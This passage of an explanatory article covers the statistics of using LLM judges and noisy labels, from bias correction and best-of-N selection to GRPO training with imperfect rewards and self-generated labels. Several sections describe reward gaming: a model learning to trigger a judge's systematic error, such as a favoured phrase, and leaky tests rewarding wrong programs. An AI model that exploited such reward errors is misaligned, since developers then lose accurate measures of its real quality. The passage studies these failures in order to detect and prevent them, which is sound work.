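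*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. At a prevalence of 5%, C has a squared correlation of 0.20, which is at the lower threshold. The judge that passes 75% of bad answers is below that threshold, with a squared correlation of 0.10 for a model with a true rate of 60% (own calculation).

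### High agreement and false findings

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run statistical tests on its uncorrected scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with equally good systems, so every significant difference was a false positive. The simulated judges had biases like those of real ones, such as a preference for longer responses.

On rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, including a weighted form of kappa. Many researchers would call this "almost perfect" agreement. The false positive rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. With two-class labels, higher kappa reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

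This is probably because a judge can reach high agreement by making few random errors, even if it slightly favours one system. The fewer random errors it makes, the more easily a small bias becomes statistically significant. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of answers, its estimate can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. Two models could then appear in the wrong order even if they differed by almost 30 points.

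More judge labels make such a false finding look more certain. Suppose two models each break the rules in 5% of their replies, but C flags 10% of one model's fine replies and 12% of the other's. The measured rates would be 13.5% and 15.4%. With 1,000 replies per model, the difference is 1.2 standard errors and would probably not be significant. With 10,000, it is 3.8 standard errors (own calculation).

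Arawjo's software package evalstats applies prediction-powered inference to nine common statistical tests. In simulations, the corrected tests kept false positives near the intended rate, even when a judge had several biases at once. The correction requires people to label a random sample. If they label only the answers they find easy or interesting, the estimate of the judge's bias may itself be biased.

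### Error rates that differ between models

With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the company can estimate the judge's error rates once and, if they stay the same, reuse them for models with very different true rates. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI becomes biased in that situation. If the company used the human labels from the 60% model to correct the 80% model's score with unweighted PPI, it would estimate 64.2% (own calculation).

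Reusing error rates worked well in one case. Jain and colleagues estimated the rates from the human labels for five models, then used them to predict the share of valid feedback from a sixth. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points. Using the average of the other five models as the prediction would have given errors of up to 7 points (own calculation).

In other cases, the error rates differ between models. The wrong answers of a strong model may be more convincing than those of a weak one, for example. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error for large samples:

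bias = [θ × (s − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t)]/J₀

Here s and t are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new model, and s₀, t₀ and J₀ are the values from the answer key. Dividing by J₀ magnifies any mismatch. Suppose the new model's true rate is 60% and the judge passes 80% of its bad answers instead of the 75% measured in the key. The corrected estimate would be 69.5%, so a five-point change in one error rate produces a 9.5-point error. With a J₀ of 0.70, the same change would produce an error of less than three points (own calculation).

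Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for two models on two subjects from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

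In biology, both judges were close to trivial on Gemma's answers but not on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. In a simulation with J values of 0.3 and 0.6, this shared correction produced scores further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference in J could be zero, but warns that passing this check is not enough. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to 0.02. This interval includes zero, so it passes the check, but it also includes differences large enough to spoil the comparison. Measuring J for each model also uses up many of the human labels that sharing was meant to save.

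The problem can be worse for agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. A judge reads the record of those actions, and records differ in length and type between agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of records but 18–48% in the longest third. They did not repeat that analysis, and they caution that length may not be the only cause. If length were the only cause, judges would miss more of the successes of an agent that took more steps, and error rates measured on an agent that took fewer steps would not correct for this.

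In their partly simulated benchmark of four agents, correcting with a single pair of error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the correct ranking in 250 runs, even though the rates were exactly right for the answer key. The researchers designed the benchmark to contain such differences, so the results show how badly the correction can fail but not how often it does.

Measuring separate error rates for each kind of record takes many labels. With 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, 4,800 human labels still left about a fifth of the agents' records in combinations with too few examples. Ameur and colleagues instead recommend randomly choosing some of each agent's records for human review. A statistical model predicts whether each record is a success, and the reviewed records correct its predictions:

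estimate = average of [prediction + (human label − prediction)/probability of review]

The last term applies only to reviewed records. As with PPI, the result is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the company controls which records people review. In the benchmark, this kept the bias below 0.3 points.

The company should also decide in advance when to stop reviewing. When researchers simulated recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every record, every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of runs. Ameur and colleagues offer a wider interval that stays valid however often the company checks it.

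### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Judges also help choose which answer a user sees. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same prompt and the judge picks one. The judge has to tell those answers apart, and a high correlation with human ratings across all prompts does not show that it can.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

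The overall correlation was higher because some prompts receive better answers than others, and both the judge's scores and the reference scores reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge that gave all four answers the average reference score for their prompt would therefore have an overall correlation of 0.90 (own calculation), but its scores would be trivial for selection because it would choose among the four answers at random.

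GPT-5's labels were closer to trivial than its scale of 0 to 100 suggests, because it used only about 20 different scores and tied about two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Part of the problem was the scoring method rather than an inability to tell answers apart. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg compared separate scores with a direct question about which answer was better. The direct question reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores were tied but the reference scores were not, the direct choice was right 78.5% of the time.

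The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which the judge almost always rejected. The gain was also less consistent when the judge chose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons. Most of the answers in the main test came from different models or instructions, whereas companies usually choose among several answers from one model. A company that uses best-of-N selection should therefore test the judge on groups of answers from its own system and measure how much better the chosen answers are than randomly chosen ones.

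## What trivial labels do to a model trained on them

A company may also use its labels to train a model. A classifier trained on labeller C's past answers can check far more chatbot replies than C can, but it learns to predict C's labels, including C's mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow the learning, but mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the model can learn the pattern.

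### Training a classifier on noisy labels

Call the classifier in training the student. For each reply, it estimates the chance that the labeller would flag it. If the labeller's errors depend only on the true class, that chance is

chance of a flag = FPR + J × true chance of a violation

This is the previous section's formula for the measured rate, applied to one reply at a time. C has a 10% chance of flagging a reply that is certainly fine and an 80% chance of flagging a certain violation. As long as J is positive, a reply that is more likely to be a violation gets a higher estimate, so with enough data the student ranks replies in the same order as if it had learned from correct labels.

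If J is 0, a student model can't learn from the labels which replies to flag. Labeller B flags 2% of replies at random, so the best possible student estimates a 2% chance for every reply. If the student flags only replies with an estimate above 50%, it marks everything "fine", as labeller A does. More labels from B would only make the estimate of 2% more precise.

More data can make up for an informative labeller's mistakes. When each feature of a reply changes the chance of a violation only slightly, a noisy label is worth about M² correct labels, where M is again the Matthews correlation. At a prevalence of 5%, M² is 0.20 for C, so the student needs about five times as many labels from C as it would need correct ones (own calculation).

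### When the usual threshold hides the rare class

Suppose a cautious labeller catches 40% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of fine replies. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 of which are violations, it flags 20 violations and 19 fine replies. Its J is 0.38, so its labels are informative, but even the most obvious violation has only a 40% chance of being flagged. A student that learned these chances perfectly and used the common threshold of 50% would never flag anything. Accuracy would barely reveal the problem, since the labeller is right on 95.1% of replies and the student on 95.0% (own calculation).

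The student's estimates still contain the information, and the company can recover it by moving the threshold. To flag replies whose true chance of being a violation is above t, it should use

threshold = FPR + J × t

For t = 0.5, this gives a threshold of 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.21. A student's estimate as low as 0.30 corresponds to a true chance of 74%. With C's labels the right threshold is 0.45, so using the usual 0.5 does little harm (own calculation).

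The company needs an answer key to estimate the FPR and J. Without one, it can set the threshold at the labeller's overall flag rate, which is 3.9% for the cautious labeller. For any positive J, a reply's estimate is above the flag rate exactly when its true chance of being a violation is above the prevalence (own derivation). This threshold gives the highest balanced accuracy, but it raises many false alarms when violations are rare, because it flags every reply that is more likely than average to be a violation.

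A small J magnifies errors, as it does when correcting a measured rate. An error of 0.02 in the student's estimate changes the implied true chance by about 5 percentage points when J is 0.38, but by 40 points when J is 0.05.

### Labelling errors that a student can learn

The formula fails if the labeller's errors depend on something in the student's input. Judge F from the section on shared mistakes has a J of 0 but flags 90% of short replies and 5% of long ones. A student trained on F's labels would learn to flag short replies. On new replies it would match F's labels 94% of the time, compared with 78% for a student that flags nothing (own calculation). The student would have learned nothing about violations, though its high agreement with F could be mistaken for successful training.

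A partly careless labeller causes a similar problem. If C read only the English replies and marked the rest "fine", the student would learn that replies in other languages are always fine. No threshold could fix this, because the student's estimate would be 0 for all those replies. The company would notice either problem only by testing the student against labels from another source, such as an answer key that covers every language.

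### Constant rewards in GRPO

When labels serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers that the model writes to the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the usual formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / (group's standard deviation + ε)

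Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all eight answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update, so the model learns nothing from a judge that approves every answer.

An almost constant judge can be worse than a constant one. If it approves seven answers and rejects one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. If the rejection was arbitrary, training pushes the model strongly away from an answer that was no worse than the rest. A judge that rejects 2% of answers at random would do this in about 15% of groups of eight (own calculation). Scoring on a scale doesn't prevent this, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Seven scores of 9 and one of 8 produce the same advantages as seven passes and one failure, so judges whose scores cluster near the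 top of the scale can still cause large updates.

A constant judge does less harm when it supplies only part of the reward. In Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, one model writes out its reasoning and a second, fixed model uses it to produce an answer or a program. Half of the reward is the result of an automatic check. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. Han and colleagues prove that if the quality score is the same number c for every answer in the group, the expected reward is

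0.5 × (1 + c) × success rate with the reasoning − 0.5 × c × success rate without it

The last term is the same for the whole group, so GRPO cancels it. The expected reward then ranks the reasoning only by how often it leads to success, as if there were no quality score.

Their experiment came close to this case. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score the reasoning, and it gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. The model trained with this judge scored 51.5% on four sets of programming tests, compared with 52.3% for training on the automatic check alone and 54.9% for training with a scoring model built for the purpose. The first two scores differ by about nine of 1,228 test items (own calculation), so the judge may have made no difference, as the proof predicts.

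### How the sign of J sets the direction of training

Suppose a model answers a prompt well with probability θ, and the judge's errors are random once the quality of the answer is fixed. A good answer then earns an average reward equal to the judge's sensitivity, and a bad one earns the FPR. The average over all answers is q = FPR + Jθ, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the expected advantages are

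good answer: J × (1 − θ)/σ

bad answer: −J × θ/σ

The difference between them is J/σ. Rad and colleagues first treat each response as a single choice between "good" and "bad". With small training steps, θ then changes at the rate

change in θ = learning rate × [θ(1 − θ)]² × J/σ

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether θ rises or falls. If J is positive, the model improves until nearly all its answers are good. If J is negative, it gets worse until nearly all are bad. If J is 0, θ only drifts at random. Training also cannot start if θ is 0, because there are no good answers to reward.

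Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that when J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change where the model ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. More exactly, in a large group, training speed as a fraction of the speed with perfect rewards equals the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The lenient judge from the previous section passes 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, so its J is 0.21. If 60% of the answers are good, training with this judge moves at 31% of full speed (own calculation).

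Many training runs also include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, this penalty makes θ settle between 0 and 1, above its original value if J is positive and below it if J is negative.

To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python tasks, with eight answers per task. They ran unit tests on each program, then changed verdicts at random to produce set error rates. The table shows the share of 594 new tasks that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

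| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change fits the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as correct ones. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than the formula implies. At the original success rate, the push towards bad answers should have been less than a tenth as strong as the push towards good ones under perfect rewards (own calculation). Rad and colleagues suggest that a software rule may have contributed by giving no reward to answers over the length limit, even if they would have been correct.

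The type of error also matters. In the two runs with a J of 0.3, rejecting 70% of correct programs did less damage than rewarding 70% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about the speed of learning late in training, but that result implies the opposite, that close to perfect accuracy, learning is faster if the judge never rejects a correct answer. The advantage formula explains the finding for a model that still fails most tasks. With a success rate of 12.8% and groups of eight, the expected advantage of correct answers is 0.75 higher than that of wrong ones if the judge's only errors are rejecting correct answers, and 0.60 higher if its only errors are approving wrong ones. The order reverses once the model solves more than half of its tasks (own calculation).

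### Errors that repeat on the same items

Rad and colleagues sampled each error anew, but a real test suite makes the same mistake every time it runs on the same program. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

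Repeated errors also make an overall J misleading, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. If 10% of a company's mathematics questions have wrong reference answers, a program that checks the model's answers against the reference answers could have an overall J close to 0.9. But on the faulty questions J is negative, and training favours the wrong reference answer whenever the model produces it (own calculation).

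In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much harm such errors do in practice. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. These tests are "leaky" because they let some wrong programs pass. One group of models trained on rewards from these tests, and another on rewards from MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Both groups trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

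On 292 new tasks, the Qwen model trained with the stricter tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more than the one trained with the leaky tests. The 90% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. Both versions improved on the original model. The leaky tests inflated the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher than with the stricter tests.

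Much of that reward went to programs that were in fact wrong. Some of the additional tests are faulty, so failing them does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them. The audit confirmed 47.57% as wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. For two other model families, the figures were 45.37% and 62.78%. These shares are exploratory, and the Qwen figure fell from 68.84% as the audit rules became stricter.

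However, the wrong programs' share of the rewarded answers stayed about the same in two families and fell in the third. A second experiment with 800 steps found no growth either, although it could easily have missed a small rise in one of its two families. Zhang concludes that the tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models were already making. Untrained models produced many of the same wrong outputs, and on the task with the largest number of persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another.

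These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang does not extend them to larger models or longer training. The study also offers a check that a company can run with little computation before training. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs wrongly rewarded during training. Repairing the tests for just 18 tasks would remove about half of the errors.

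Systematic errors did much more damage in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), where Egashira and colleagues deliberately added them to the rewards. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any number within a certain distance of the correct answer. By the end of training, it accepted nearly all of the wrong answers that the model still gave. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on only one side of the correct answer. This stricter checker produced worse results, apparently because the rewards pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate every time. The error rate at the start of training was therefore a poor predictor of the damage.

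A judge's J can start high and become negative during training. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good answers and rejects all bad ones, except that it always approves answers containing a certain phrase. If 5% of the bad answers contain the phrase, J is 0.75. As training removes the other bad answers, only those with the phrase remain, and the judge approves all of them. J is then 0.80 − 1, or −0.20, and training begins to favour the phrase over good answers (own calculation). How soon this happens depends on how often the model uses the phrase at the start. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model initially showed the rewarded behaviour and how closely that behaviour was associated with correct answers.

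This may also explain why Zhang found so little harm. The leaky tests accepted different wrong programs on different tasks, so no single trick worked everywhere. If a judge rewards long answers or a confident tone, the model can use the same trick on every prompt. A J measured before training soon goes out of date, so a company can watch for this by having people regularly check a small random sample of the rewarded answers during training.

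### Gains from random rewards

A model's test score can rise during training even when the rewards are random, so a rising score doesn't show that the labels are informative. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that the gains occurred in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which improved even when the rewards favoured wrong answers.

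Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse, much as expected from the sign of J. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training with faulty rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers rather than reason.

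Another explanation, from Zhang, is that the gains Shao and colleagues found come from a bias caused by clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are. It also notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, so part of a gain may come from a format that made the original score too low. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, clipping has only a minor effect when training steps are small. But when J is 0, the main effect disappears, and minor effects such as clipping can decide the outcome.

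A third possibility is that the prompt already brings out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes strengthen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem, even though it contained no real problem.

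These explanations can all be partly right, and a company can protect itself without choosing between them. It can train a second copy of the model with the same settings but shuffle the rewards among the answers to each prompt, so that they carry no information. Only an improvement beyond that copy's is evidence that the labels helped. In Shao and colleagues' results, correct rewards added 7.7 points to the gain from random rewards, about a quarter of the total gain. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, they added 7.4 of the 8.0 points gained (own calculation). Testing both copies on new problems would also reduce the risk of giving credit for memorised answers.

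### Models that label their own training data

Some methods do without outside labels and train a model on labels it has generated itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce one called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model, using the score

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

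To calculate mutual predictability, the method has the model estimate the probability of each label after seeing all the other labelled items, then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. This sum is high if all the labels seem to follow one rule. The weight α starts at 50.

The simplest rule is to give every item the same label. After reading 159 statements labelled "true", a model may well expect the next label to be "true" whatever the statement is. If it gives each of 160 identical labels a probability of 99%, mutual predictability is −1.6. A sensible set of labels that the model predicts with 80% confidence would score lower, at −35.7 (own calculation), so this measure alone would favour the constant labeller.

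The contradiction term is meant to prevent this. In one task, the model judges statements of the form "response A is better than response B". Each pair of responses appears in both orders, and the two statements cannot both be true. If the model labelled every statement "true", each pair would contain a contradiction.

But the penalty is weak. Each contradiction counted lowers the score by 1, while raising one label's probability from 80% to 99% adds about 10.7 when α is 50 (own calculation). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly. It starts with a few randomly labelled items, usually eight, then repeatedly picks an item and gives it the label that is most likely under the model. If this creates a contradiction, ICM tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two conflicting items and keeps the one with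 the best score. It accepts any change that raises the total score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor solutions.

Without the consistency rules, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, the task of comparing responses. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where the model judges whether answers to questions are true. There, the consistency rule only forbids labelling two different answers to the same question "true", so labelling every answer "false" would not break it. The model's own knowledge must therefore have prevented that outcome.

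The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after training on labels from different sources. The reference labels are correct labels, except on Alpaca, where each came from a single human annotator.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Judging true and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
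| Comparing responses (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

ICM came within about one point of correct labels on three tasks and did better than the human labels on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. In this test, the models saw the labels as examples in the prompt, and ICM's labels always gave better results. Equally accurate sets of labels can therefore have different effects, depending on which items are wrong.

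In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to train a reward model, then used that model to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they do not show directly that people would rate the two assistants equally.

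Labels can be consistent with each other and still describe the wrong property. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they did not give the model this rule. ICM did no better than random guessing. Its labels could have been perfectly consistent with the model's own standard for a good poem and still had a J of 0.

Both problems would affect a company that tried this method on its 1,000 chatbot replies. Any number of replies can be fine at once, so labelling them all "fine" would create no contradictions, and each label would be easy to predict from the others. Asking the model which of two replies breaks the rules more seriously, then asking again with the order swapped, would rule out a constant answer. The company would still need some replies with known labels to check whether the model is applying the company's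 rules or a different standard.
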